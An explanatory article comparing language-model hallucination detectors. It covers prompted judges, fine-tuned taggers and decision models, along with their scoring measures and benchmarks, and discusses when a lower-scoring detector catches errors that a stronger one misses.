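# Comparing hallucination detectors across models, and how a weaker model can catch errors a stronger one misses

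## What hallucination detectors do and how they are scored

A hallucination detector is a model or program that checks whether text from a language model, called the generator, contains false or unsupported statements. Some detectors give a single verdict on a whole answer, while others mark the words that are wrong.

The word "hallucination" has two main senses. In the first, the text conflicts with a source given to the generator. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) includes an example in which the source passage puts the best ultrasound pictures between weeks 24 and 30 of pregnancy, but the answer puts them between weeks 20 and 32. In the second sense, the text conflicts with facts about the world, regardless of what the generator was given. *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai et al., 2024) includes the example of a sentence that gives Lionel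 Messi's birthday as 12 June 1987 instead of 24 June.

Both senses usually include unsupported statements as well as contradicted ones. For example, Mishra and colleagues count a model's claim that Messi likes to sing for his family as an error because no evidence on the web confirms or refutes it.

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, call the first property source faithfulness and the second factuality, and a statement can pass one test and fail the other. For example, a restaurant may take credit cards, but a write-up that says so is unfaithful if the business record doesn't mention payment. The RAGTruth annotators marked such statements as hallucinations. A statement can also be faithful but false if the source itself is wrong. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, use "hallucination" more broadly, to include answers that contradict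 themselves and answers that ignore an instruction. So before comparing two detectors, it helps to check that both were meant to detect the same kinds of error.

### Kinds of detector

The most familiar kind of detector is a prompted language model. It takes an instruction, the answer to check and the source if there is one, and returns ordinary text. The instruction can ask for a yes or no, a list of the wrong phrases, or a copy of the answer with tags around the wrong parts. Mitrović, Cornelius and colleagues (2025), in *Swushroomsia at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, asked for tags and discarded any tagged phrase that did not exactly match the original wording. A prompted detector needs no training, but each check requires a full call to a model that is often large.

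A fine-tuned tagger is usually much smaller. It starts as an encoder, a model that reads text but doesn't write it, and its developers train it further on answers whose errors are already marked. The tagger reads the source, question and answer together and gives each token of the answer (a word or piece of a word) a label or score. Neighbouring flagged tokens form a span. LettuceDetect, one of the detectors that Huang and Lane (2026) tested in *SHAM-Bench*, works this way. So does the tagger that Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) trained in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, which has 307 million parameters, the adjustable numbers usually counted to measure a model's size. Niu and colleagues took an intermediate approach and fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, a text-writing model with 13 billion parameters, to write out the hallucinated phrases directly.

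Other detectors use a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. A small classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers go with false statements, and it usually gives one score for the whole response. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) call these methods white-box because they need access to the model's internals. Black-box methods use only the text, and gray-box methods use the probabilities that the generator gave to its own tokens. White-box methods are of little use on a generator that is available only through an online interface. Belikova and Rykov note a partial workaround, in which a separate open model processes the text and supplies the hidden states instead.

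The newest kind is the decision model. It takes the same text as a prompted model, but it can only choose from a fixed list of verdicts, and it gives a probability for each. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish three forms of question: a choice among options, a true-or-false judgement, and a grade on a scale. They built their decision model from an ordinary language model by taking the probabilities for the first token of its answer and keeping only those for tokens that stand for allowed options. The model therefore answers in one pass through the network. They also trained it so that this immediate answer would match the one it reached after writing out its reasoning.

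Decision models are cheap to run. When Liu and colleagues had five of them check 2,675 answers against their sources, each cost between $0.09 and $1.09, compared with $10.97 for gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Not all decision models are tiny, and Perplexity's Decider, one of the five, has 27 billion parameters (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026). A decision model also can't mark a phrase on its own, so someone has to split the answer into pieces first and ask about each one. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) used this approach, with the decision model Jev giving verdicts on 495 separate claims.

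### Units of judgement

A detector can judge a whole response, a sentence, a span (a continuous stretch of words or characters) or a single token. Some detectors break the response into separate factual claims and judge those.

Span labels can be converted into labels for tokens, sentences or whole responses. Huang and Lane count a token as hallucinated if it overlaps a marked span, and a sentence as hallucinated if any part of it does. By the same logic, a response is hallucinated if it contains a marked span. But a response label doesn't show where the error is, so, as Belikova and Rykov point out, converting it into spans requires a further step to locate the error.

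Marking spans is harder than judging a whole response. A detector can correctly flag a response after finding only one of its errors, or even for the wrong reason. To mark the spans correctly, it has to find every error and decide where each begins and ends, in text where most of the words are usually fine. People also find marking spans harder. The two annotators who read each RAGTruth response agreed 91.8% of the time on whole responses and 78.8% on spans.

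Detectors' scores drop by more than that. Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo, a leading model of the time, and it had an F1 score (defined below) of 63.4% on responses but 28.3% on spans. Their own fine-tuned Llama fell from 78.7% to 52.7%. Those models are old now, but the gap remains. In Huang and Lane's 2026 tests, a prompted GPT-5-mini scored 0.69 on sentences and 0.50 on spans.

### The measures, on one short answer

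Scoring a detector requires a gold label, the reference annotation that counts as correct. Rykov and colleagues illustrate theirs with a passage about Japan Airlines, which describes the company as Japan's flag carrier and dates its full privatisation to 1987. Suppose a generator produces this longer, invented answer of twenty words:

> After a public vote, Japan Airlines became fully private in 1989. The airline is also the flag carrier of Japan.

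The year is wrong and the passage doesn't mention a vote, so the gold label covers five words, "After a public vote" and "1989". If a detector marks "After a public vote" and "flag carrier", four of its six marked words are real hallucinations. The other two are false alarms, which are sound words that the detector marks. The year is a miss, a hallucination that the detector leaves unmarked. The remaining thirteen words are sound, and the detector correctly leaves them unmarked.

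| Measure | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | hallucinated words flagged ÷ all hallucinated words | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Precision | hallucinated words flagged ÷ all words flagged | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) | 0.73 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and the share of sound words passed | (4/5 + 13/15) ÷ 2 = 0.83 |
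| Intersection over union (IoU) | words in both the gold label and the detector's marks ÷ words in either | 4/7 = 0.57 |

F1 and IoU use the same counts, and on a single answer IoU equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1). Huang and Lane therefore expect the two to rank detectors in much the same order, though averaging over many answers can still change it.

Balanced accuracy also gives credit for leaving sound text alone, but a detector can't score well on it by flagging nothing. Such a detector would be right about 15 of the 20 words here, or 75%, yet its balanced accuracy would be 0.50, the same as random guessing. Liu and colleagues use balanced accuracy for whole responses because their test sets hold unequal numbers of sound and hallucinated items.

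Balanced accuracy does not show how many of a detector's flags are wrong. If the same five bad words appeared among 150 sound ones instead of 15, and the detector flagged sound words at the same rate, it would raise 20 false alarms alongside its four correct flags. Balanced accuracy would still be 0.83, but precision would drop from 0.67 to 0.17. When hallucinations are rare, a detector with respectable balanced accuracy can still waste most of a checker's time on false alarms.

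The score also depends on the unit. For the whole response, the detector is correct, because it flagged an answer that contains errors. For sentences, it has perfect recall but a precision of one half, because it also flagged the second sentence, which has no errors. It found only one of the two separate errors, yet its recall over words is 0.80, because it caught the four-word phrase and missed the one-word date.

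Many detectors produce a score rather than a yes or no, and the user picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Liu and colleagues set this threshold at a probability of 0.5. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. Some studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked hallucinated item gets a higher score than a randomly picked sound one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

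### Four test sets

**RAGTruth** is named after retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and a model writes its answer from them. Niu and colleagues collected 17,790 responses from six models on three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing businesses from structured records. Two people marked the spans in each response that conflicted with the source or weren't supported by it, with a third review where they differed considerably. 43% of the responses contained at least one such span.

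**FAVABench**, from Mishra and colleagues, tests factuality. Two students annotated each answer that ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama-2-Chat gave to 200 information-seeking prompts, marking six types of error. The models made these errors themselves, although some later papers list the set as synthetic. The same paper artificially inserted errors into the training data for its detector, FAVA.

**Mu-SHROOM** comes from a 2025 competition on marking hallucinated spans in 14 languages, and its test set has 1,902 answers. Several people marked each answer, with an average of nearly eleven in the English part. The "soft" label for each stretch of text is the share of annotators who marked it. The "hard" label consists of the stretches that more than half of them marked. The organisers computed character-level IoU against the hard label.

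**PsiloQA** is far larger, with 63,792 training and 2,897 test answers, also in 14 languages. Rykov and colleagues had GPT-4o write questions and correct answers from Wikipedia passages, had 24 other models answer without seeing the passage, and then had GPT-4o mark the errors in those answers. On 100 English answers, GPT-4o's marks had an IoU of 71% with the combined marks of three people, compared with 77% between individual people. The labels are therefore decent, but a high score on PsiloQA means that a detector agrees with GPT-4o.

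Scores on the same dataset are not always comparable. Niu and colleagues report a span F1 of 58% for their fine-tuned Llama on RAGTruth's question-answering task, while Huang and Lane report 87% for the same model. The scores probably differ because Huang and Lane average over answers. About seven in ten of RAGTruth's question-answering responses have no marked error, and a detector that flags nothing in such a response gets a full score for it.

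### What "weaker" means

People call a model weaker for at least three reasons: it has a lower detection score, has fewer parameters, or is less capable in general. From here on, "weaker" means having a lower average score on the detection task being discussed, unless otherwise noted.

The three often go together. Duan and colleagues found that the accuracy of Kev, a family of open decision models, rose from about 50% at 0.8 billion parameters to 77% at 27 billion on a broad mix of tasks. But they don't always go together. The 307-million-parameter tagger of Rykov and colleagues had a higher IoU on PsiloQA than a prompted model a hundred times its size in all 14 languages, though it had the advantage of training on labels from the same process. In *FRED* (2025), a small fine-tuned version of Microsoft's Phi-4 detected errors in FAVA data slightly better than OpenAI's much more capable o3,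 with an F1 of 92.1 against 89.7.

The more generally capable of two models can be the worse hallucination detector, even when neither has been specially trained on the test set. On Duan and colleagues' broad benchmark, GPT-6-Luna's accuracy was 80.9% and Jev's was 78.4%. When Liu and colleagues used both models to check RAGTruth answers, Luna's balanced accuracy was 64% and Jev's was 83%. The two studies used different prompts and settings, so the size of the reversal may not mean much, but a general benchmark would have been a poor guide to which model to use.

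If a second detector marked only the word "1989" in the Japan Airlines answer, its recall would be 0.20 and its F1 would be 0.33, compared with an F1 of 0.73 for the first detector. It would also score lower on balanced accuracy and IoU. Yet this weaker detector would catch the one error that the stronger one missed. How often does this happen with real detectors, and when is it worth running the weaker one as well, given its false alarms and its cost?

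## How one score hides which errors a detector misses

Detectors with lower average scores quite often catch errors that higher-scoring ones miss, and the average doesn't show which errors each detector caught. Belikova and Rykov define a score as the expected value of a metric over one benchmark's mix of texts, labels and annotation rules. A score defined this way depends on both the detector and the benchmark, and two detectors with the same score can make very different mistakes.

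### The threshold

Liu and colleagues gave the same 9,852 items to gpt-6-sol ("Sol") and to five decision models, including Perplexity's Decider, Jev and GPT-6-Luna ("Luna"). On the 2,675 items from RAGTruth, Decider and Sol both had a balanced accuracy of about 82.7%. But Decider missed 31.5% of the hallucinated responses and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the sound ones, while Sol missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%.

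These rates are easier to compare as counts. Suppose a system produces 1,000 responses, 50 of which contain hallucinations, and each judge's error rates stay as they were on RAGTruth:

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | 34 | 30 | 53% |
| Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | 47 | 274 | 15% |
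| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 40 | 137 | 22% |
| Luna | 64.0% | 2% | 70% | 49 | 665 | 7% |

Sol would catch 13 more hallucinations than Decider, but it would raise about 19 extra false alarms for each additional hallucination caught. That might be worthwhile for a hospital but a nuisance for a shop's chatbot. Balanced accuracy can't determine which detector suits a particular use, because it gives a percentage point in the miss rate the same weight as a percentage point in the false alarm rate, however many responses each represents.

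The share of responses flagged would also be a misleading estimate of how often the generator hallucinates. The true rate in this example is 5%, but Decider would flag 6% of responses, Sol 32% and Luna 71%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction for this kind of bias, which requires both of the judge's error rates. Here, subtracting the false-alarm rate from the share of responses flagged, then dividing by recall minus the false-alarm rate, gives 5% for every judge.

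Luna is the clearest example of a weaker detector catching more hallucinations. Its balanced accuracy is almost 19 points below Sol's, yet it misses only 2% of hallucinated responses. It misses so few because it flags most responses, including 70% of the sound ones. A detector that flagged every response would miss no hallucinations, even if it couldn't recognise them.

Luna's extra catches may mean little, because adding random flags to Sol's verdicts would catch about as many hallucinations at the same false-alarm rate. If a detector has recall *R* and false-alarm rate *F*, and we flag at random a share *r* of the responses it passed, recall rises to *R* + *r*(1 − *R*) and the false-alarm rate rises to *F* + *r*(1 − *F*). With *r* at about 0.58, Sol's false-alarm rate would match Luna's 70%, and its recall would be about 97.5%, compared with Luna's 98%.

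The same calculation gives a different result for Sol and Decider. If Decider flagged extra responses at random until its false-alarm rate matched Sol's, its recall would rise to only 77%, well short of Sol's 94%. This doesn't prove that Sol recognises errors that Decider can't, because lowering Decider's threshold would add the responses it had scored as most doubtful, which should work better than choosing at random. These totals also don't show whether the two detectors caught the same errors, which requires comparing their results item by item.

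Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human observers, separates sensitivity from bias. Sensitivity is how well an observer tells two kinds of item apart, and bias is the tendency to give one answer more than the other. A common measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(recall) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations. On the RAGTruth items, *d′* is about 2.3 for Decider, 2.1 for Sol, 1.9 for Jev and 1.5 for Luna. Luna has the lowest *d′* of the four even though it has the highest recall. These values assume that each detector's scores for sound and hallucinated items form two bell curves of equal width, which may not be true.

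Sensitivity and bias aren't always easy to separate. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested three language models in 168,000 trials to see whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, would change only bias. Temperature changed sensitivity too. So if a new setting makes a detector flag more text, the detector's ability to tell sound text from hallucinated text may also have changed.

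How readily a detector flags text also varies with the task. Luna flagged most of the error-free text in RAGTruth, but on ContraDoc, a set of documents with planted self-contradictions, Liu and colleagues found that it missed 56% of the errors and had a false-alarm rate of only 8%. Jev missed 81% of the contradictions in a set of step-by-step reasoning chains, yet it wrongly flagged 56% of the responses that had followed their instructions.

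Changing the question can change how many answers a detector flags, even when the text stays the same. Decider flagged 42% of 153 sound answers from FAVABench when the researchers asked whether each answer contradicted known facts, and 16% when they asked whether it contained fabricated facts.

This is partly a threshold problem. On RAGTruth, Luna was right less than half the time when its stated confidence was anywhere between 0.55 and 0.95. Since most of its verdicts in that range were flags, a threshold well above the usual 0.5 would probably have removed more false alarms than correct flags. But a user would need labelled examples from their own task to find the right threshold.

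The pattern also appears in real conversations. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) introduces AuthenHallu, a test set built from 400 conversations between people and chatbots. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 responses, though they agreed only moderately with each other. The researchers then asked six open models to judge each response without any sources to check it against.

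Qwen-3-32B had the best F1, at 63.9, and Gemma-3-27B was second at 61.7. But Gemma had higher recall, at 72.1% against Qwen's 64.5%, so it caught about 181 hallucinations while Qwen caught about 162. Based on the two models' precision, Gemma also raised about 61 more false alarms, so it flagged about 80 more responses in total. Flagging 80 responses at random from those Qwen did not flag would have caught about 13 hallucinations, so Gemma's net gain of 19 was a little better than chance.

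Meta's smaller Llama model caught slightly more hallucinations than its larger one. Llama-3.1-8B had a recall of 49.0% (about 123 caught), while Llama-3.3-70B, with almost nine times as many parameters, had 45.8% (about 115). But the smaller model also raised about 16 more false alarms, and both had a balanced accuracy of about 65%. The smaller model seems to have flagged slightly more readily, with little sign that it was better at recognising hallucinations.

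### The kind of error

Detectors also differ in which errors they are good at, so their ranking can change with the type of hallucination. These are the balanced accuracies (%) from Liu and colleagues, including two further decision models, Liquid AI's d1 and Cloudflare's clef:

| Type of error | Decider | Jev | Luna | d1 | clef | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9 | 75.0 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 72.1 | 81.6 |
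| Fabricates or overclaims | 79.9 | 80.7 | 82.7 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 82.0 |
| Isn't supported by the source | 82.7 | 82.5 | 64.0 | 75.8 | 68.2 | 82.7 |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3 | 69.0 | 67.0 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 77.1 |
| Ignores an instruction | 71.1 | 61.8 | 54.2 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 78.9 |

Luna is the best judge of fabrication and the worst on two other types. Jev is level with Sol on unsupported claims but 17 points behind on ignored instructions. However, the error types come from different datasets, which may explain some of these gaps. For example, on HADTest, where GPT-4o planted the errors, all six judges did 12 to 18 points better on fabrications than on contradictions, but there was no consistent gap on FAVABench, where the errors are natural.

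A finer breakdown shows where the misses are. The figures below show each judge's recall (%):

| Hallucinated items | Number | Decider | Jev | Luna | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, one marked span | 590 | 57 | 71 | 97 | 91 |
| RAGTruth, two marked spans | 206 | 81 | 90 | 99 | 99 |
| RAGTruth, three or more | 147 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| RAGTruth, evident errors | 866 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 95 |
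| RAGTruth, subtle errors only | 77 | 42 | 55 | 97 | 78 |
| ContraDoc, contradiction inserted | 178 | 91 | 84 | 73 | 93 |
| ContraDoc, sentence replaced | 271 | 32 | 29 | 25 | 53 |
| FAVABench, invented facts | 48 | 67 | 85 | 100 | 71 |
| FAVABench, subjective or unverifiable | 138 | 35 | 70 | 80 | 54 |

Detectors are much more likely to flag responses with more errors, probably because each error gives them another chance. If Decider had a 57% chance of detecting each error independently, it would flag 82% of responses with two errors and 92% of those with three. It actually flagged 81% of responses with two errors and 96% of those with three or more. The same calculation also fits Jev's results well.

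Response-level recall therefore makes a detector look better than it is on text with many errors. About 85% of the responses that Decider missed had only one marked error. To add much, a second detector would have to be good at catching the only error in a response. On a test set full of responses with many errors, the two detectors might score almost equally well.

Recall also depends on how subtle the errors are. Decider's recall falls from 71% on evident errors to 42% where the annotators had marked only subtle ones, and Sol's falls from 95% to 78%. On ContraDoc, every judge did far better when the researchers had added a contradictory sentence than when they had replaced an existing one. Sol caught 90% of the contradictions there that involved a negation or a number, but only 40% of those about someone's perspective or emotions.

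Two much cheaper models beat Sol at catching the invented facts in FAVABench. Jev caught 85% of them and Luna caught all of them, against Sol's 71%. But they also raised more false alarms on the sound FAVABench answers, at 34% for Jev and 48% for Luna, compared with 22% for Sol. If Sol flagged extra answers at random until it matched those false-alarm rates, its recall would rise to about 76% at Jev's rate and 81% at Luna's. Jev and Luna still caught about five and nine more answers than that, out of 48. This is suggestive, but the sample is small, and Sol might have closed the gap with a lower threshold.

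Comparing two detectors on each kind of error can show whether differences like these come from more than the threshold. If the detectors ranked all the items in the same order, from most to least likely to be hallucinated, and differed only in their thresholds, the one that flagged more items would catch at least as many errors of every kind. So if each detector catches more errors of a different kind, they must rank the items differently.

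By that test, much of the table is less informative than it looks. In every RAGTruth row, the detectors rank in the order Luna, Sol, Jev and Decider (with one tie between Luna and Sol), which is also their order by false alarms. In the two FAVABench rows, Jev moves ahead of Sol in both orders.

On ContraDoc, by contrast, Decider caught more contradictions than Jev or Luna did, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 14% for Jev and 8% for Luna. That looks like a real difference in ability, although here it favors the stronger detector.

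The tie between Decider and Sol hides reversals, the clearest of which is between RAGTruth's tasks. When the response was a description of a business written from structured data, Decider's balanced accuracy was 86% and Sol's was 79%. On news summaries, Sol led by 82% to 72%, and on question answering they were level at 81%. Decider is therefore the better choice for checking business descriptions, and Sol for summaries. Decider raises few false alarms in general, which may account for much of its lead on structured data. Liu and colleagues also found that both judges were wrong on only 4% of the RAGTruth items, which is one reason to consider using them together.

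Methods that look inside the generator have their own strengths. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) compares several families of detector on text from Llama-3.1-8B, and no family leads on every benchmark. According to the paper, this is because hallucinations come from different failures. When a model lacks a fact, its answers tend to vary between attempts, and a detector that measures uncertainty can pick this up. There may be little uncertainty to measure if the model has a strong but wrong association, and changing keywords in the question works better in that case. But the paper assigns these categories after the fact, so users can't yet rely on them to choose a detector for a new answer.

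Changing the generator can also change how detectors rank. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) tests the same detectors on two instruction-tuned models with 3 billion parameters each. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was −0.80, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 a complete reversal. On both models, a word-overlap method that needs little compute was statistically competitive with much more elaborate ones. Two small generators are not much to generalise from, but they show that a published ranking may not hold for a different generator.

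### The training data

A fine-tuned detector's training examples determine what it learns to flag and how often. Huang and Lane tested this with SHAM-Bench, which contains 6,461 examples with human-marked spans, drawn from six datasets and covering six tasks. For tasks without source text, they had GPT-5 retrieve some so that every detector had something to check against.

The best detector by average span F1 was the Llama-2-13B model that Niu and colleagues had fine-tuned on RAGTruth, at 0.518. GPT-5-mini, which had only a prompt, was close behind at 0.498. The averages conceal large differences between tasks:

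| Task | RAGTruth-trained Llama | GPT-5-mini | LettuceDetect | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering with a source | 0.865 | 0.603 | 0.833 | 0.696 |
| Text from structured data | 0.654 | 0.528 | 0.614 | 0.243 |
| Summaries | 0.469 | 0.495 | 0.541 | 0.376 |
| Open-ended questions | 0.367 | 0.402 | 0.324 | 0.319 |
| Biographies | 0.354 | 0.525 | 0.198 | 0.244 |
| Translation | 0.398 | 0.435 | 0.382 | 0.411 |
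| **Average** | **0.518** | **0.498** | **0.482** | **0.381** |

GPT-5-mini beats the fine-tuned Llama on four of the six tasks. Llama has the higher average overall because of its large lead on the other two, whose examples all come from RAGTruth, the dataset it was trained on. Without those two tasks, the average would be 0.464 for GPT-5-mini and 0.397 for Llama.

Even among summaries, which detector scores higher depends on the dataset. Llama scored 0.835 on the summaries from RAGTruth, but 0.323 on those from FaithBench and 0.357 on those from an older collection by Zhou and colleagues. GPT-5-mini scored 0.541, 0.387 and 0.514 on the same three sets of summaries. LettuceDetect was also trained on RAGTruth and has similar strengths and weaknesses to Llama's, so it seems a less promising second detector than GPT-5-mini.

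The ranking also depends on the unit being scored. When Huang and Lane scored whole sentences instead of spans, GPT-5-mini moved into first place, with 0.691 against Llama's 0.638. Belikova and Rykov give an example in which the same set of marks scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference labels cover characters, words, entities or sentences.

Huang and Lane trace part of this pattern to how often hallucinations occurred in the training data. Most of the RAGTruth summaries that Llama trained on had few or no hallucinated words. On new datasets, Llama still flagged words at about that rate, even where errors were much more common. On Zhou's summaries, where nearly half the words are hallucinated, Llama's recall was 0.42, compared with 0.61 for GPT-5-mini.

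The English tagger that Rykov and colleagues trained on PsiloQA has the opposite problem. In its training data, 96% of the answers contained a hallucination, and it flags far too much on text where errors are rare. Its span F1 was 0.556 on Mu-SHROOM but only 0.072 on RAGTruth's question answering. It was the weakest span detector overall, with an average F1 of 0.239, yet it had the highest recall on the biographies, at 0.99. Its precision there was 0.24, and a detector that flagged every word would have had nearly the same precision, since about 23% of the words were hallucinated. As with Luna, the high recall is little evidence that the tagger is good at finding errors.

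Training can therefore produce the threshold effect as well as a real specialism, and the two are easy to confuse. A detector that learned to flag sparingly would score higher on RAGTruth, where it probably gets a full score for each error-free response it doesn't flag, but lower elsewhere.

The form of the training examples matters too. AlignScore, a sentence-level detector trained on ordinary text, had a precision of only 0.25 on responses written from structured data. Huang and Lane think it flagged so many sound sentences because its training data included no such records. FAVA, which was trained on artificial errors, scored 0.761 on RAGTruth summaries but only 0.235 on the natural errors in FAVABench, despite the shared name.

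### Reasoning

Reasoning before answering can also change a prompted model's rank. In Huang and Lane's tests, it raised GPT-5-mini's average span F1 from 0.425 to 0.498. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, improved more, from 0.298 to 0.442, which put it slightly above GPT-5-mini's score without reasoning.

Reasoning corrected different faults in different models. Without it, Qwen3-4B often flagged sound text, and its average score on examples with no hallucinations was 0.13. Reasoning raised that to 0.67. The non-reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, rarely flagged anything. It scored 0.28 on examples that contained hallucinations, while the reasoning version scored 0.39. GPT-5-mini gained most on text from structured data, mostly because it raised fewer false alarms. Its precision there rose from 0.27 to 0.51, and its recall from 0.58 to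 0.64.

Huang and Lane write that reasoning helped every model on every task, but their results include exceptions. OLMo's F1 on question answering with a source fell from 0.670 to 0.539, and Qwen's fell slightly on biographies and translation. The reasoning and non-reasoning versions of OLMo were trained separately, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

Even with reasoning turned on for both models, the less capable one sometimes did better. Qwen3-4B scored 0.720 on the RAGTruth summaries, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.541. On biographies, GPT-5-mini scored 0.525 to Qwen's 0.328, with twice the recall. Qwen may flag less, which helps on RAGTruth and hurts where errors are common. Some of GPT-5-mini's apparent misses may be errors in the gold labels.

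### A small trained detector against much larger judges

Training can outweigh even a very large difference in model size. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) built a test of how well detectors find errors in coding assistants' answers. They started with real fixes to open-source software and had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, plant small errors in about half of them. The errors included wrong values, unrequested behaviour, and calls to functions that don't exist. The detector receives the request, the relevant code and the answer, and must mark the exact characters that are wrong.

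The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, and compared it with two prompted models that are 60 and 275 times larger:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen, 2 billion parameters | 0.596 | 0.609 | 0.602 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, 550 billion, general prompt | 0.108 | 0.665 | 0.186 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, prompt written for the task | 0.132 | 0.589 | 0.216 |
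| gpt-oss-120b, prompt written for the task | 0.135 | 0.501 | 0.212 |
| LettuceDetect-large, trained on RAGTruth | 0.112 | 0.373 | 0.172 |

With the general prompt, Nemotron had higher recall than the fine-tuned model, but nearly 90% of the characters it marked were correct. It often marked correct new code as fabricated because the code didn't appear in the source. A fix should contain new code, so Nemotron should have checked whether the code followed from the request. The prompt written for the task raised precision only slightly and reduced recall.

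Detectors that gave one verdict per answer had a similar problem. MiniCheck-7B had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50 in a test where half the answers were hallucinated, so it flagged nearly every answer. Its F1 was still 0.67, the highest of the four detectors of this kind. On a test set with this many errors, a detector can get a relatively high F1 without separating hallucinated answers from correct ones.

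The comparison favours the fine-tuned model because Gemma planted the errors in both the training data and the test, so the detector may have learned to recognise patterns specific to Gemma's errors as well as genuine mistakes. However, the test used software projects absent from the training data, and the researchers reviewed all the test answers, using a language model to help pick out doubtful ones.

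The gap was also much smaller on text that resembles ordinary documents. On Wikipedia passages, the fine-tuned model had a span F1 of 0.817 and gpt-oss-120b had 0.658. We can reasonably conclude that large prompted models do badly on coding answers when they misunderstand what counts as support, but not that a small trained model will usually beat them.

### When the stronger detector catches more

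In other tests, the stronger models catch more errors and raise fewer false alarms. In *DELULU*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 1,951 code samples in seven programming languages. Each sample has a gap and two ways to fill it, one correct and one with a single made-up element, such as a function or package that doesn't exist. The researchers ran both versions and kept only the samples in which the correct one worked and the other failed with the expected error, which makes the labels unusually reliable.

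Each judge saw the two versions separately. In the table, "both right" is the percentage of samples on which a judge accepted the correct version and rejected the faulty one, so a judge can't raise that figure just by flagging more versions.

| Judge | Recall | Precision | Both right | Both right, packages | Both right, methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Opus | 93.8 | 98.1 | 92.1 | 83.4 | 94.6 |
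| GPT-5.2-Codex | 91.2 | 96.7 | 88.2 | 75.4 | 92.7 |
| Claude-4.6-Sonnet | 87.0 | 98.6 | 85.8 | 80.3 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.5 | 95.8 | 82.8 | 67.9 | 84.2 |
| Claude-4.5-Haiku | 83.6 | 93.4 | 77.9 | 65.6 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 84.9 | 88.9 | 74.8 | 69.2 | 78.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.3 | 86.0 | 67.7 | 56.9 | 73.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6 | 77.4 | 52.3 | 48.7 | 54.6 |

Recall and precision both rise by more than 20 points from the bottom of the table to the top. The judges also tend to struggle with the same kinds of errors. Made-up packages were the hardest category for five of the eight judges, and made-up variables, which a judge can check against the surrounding code, were the easiest for all of them. If someone already uses Claude-4.5-Opus for this task, these results give little reason to expect that adding GPT-4o-mini would help much.

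A few reversals remain. GPT-5.4-mini caught about 25 more faulty versions than Claude-4.5-Haiku, but it also rejected about 92 more correct ones, which again suggests a lower threshold. GPT-5.2-Codex was stronger than Claude-4.6-Sonnet overall and far ahead on made-up methods, yet Sonnet judged more of the package samples correctly, by 80.3% to 75.4%. On 478 samples, that means Sonnet got at least 23 right that Codex got wrong, and a tendency to flag more can't account for them by itself.

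How Erfanian and colleagues chose the samples may explain some of this. They favoured samples that had misled at least one of four judges, including GPT-5.2-Codex. An earlier Claude Sonnet model had written the faulty versions. Codex may therefore have faced a disproportionate number of samples that it was likely to get wrong.

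## Measuring whether two detectors miss different errors

If one detector finds 75% of the hallucinations in a text and another finds 55%, together they could find between 75% and 100% of them, depending on how much their misses overlap.

Take an invented example with 200 real hallucinated spans. Detector A, the stronger one, finds 150 of them, and detector B finds 110.

| | B caught | B missed | Total |
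|---|---|---|---|
| **A caught** | 95 | 55 | 150 |
| **A missed** | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| **Total** | 110 | 90 | 200 |

B caught 15 real hallucinations that A missed. Both detectors missed another 35 hallucinated spans, so running the two together can't recover those.

The table covers only real hallucinations. False alarms need a second table, built the same way from text without hallucinations. Some studies combine misses and false alarms in one table of right and wrong verdicts. This can mislead, because a detector that flags too much and one that flags too little will appear to make different errors even if they rank every item in the same order.

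### The overlap measures

For someone who already runs A, the most useful figure is B's recall on A's misses, which is 15 out of 50, or 30%. B caught 63% of the spans A caught, so it does much worse on the ones A missed. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the term "coverage" for this kind of figure, the share of the more accurate model's errors that a second model exposes by disagreeing.

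In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) instead divides the same 15 spans by B's 110 catches to get a "unique finding rate" of 14%. This is the share of B's catches that A missed, and it can be high even when B catches only a small share of the errors A misses.

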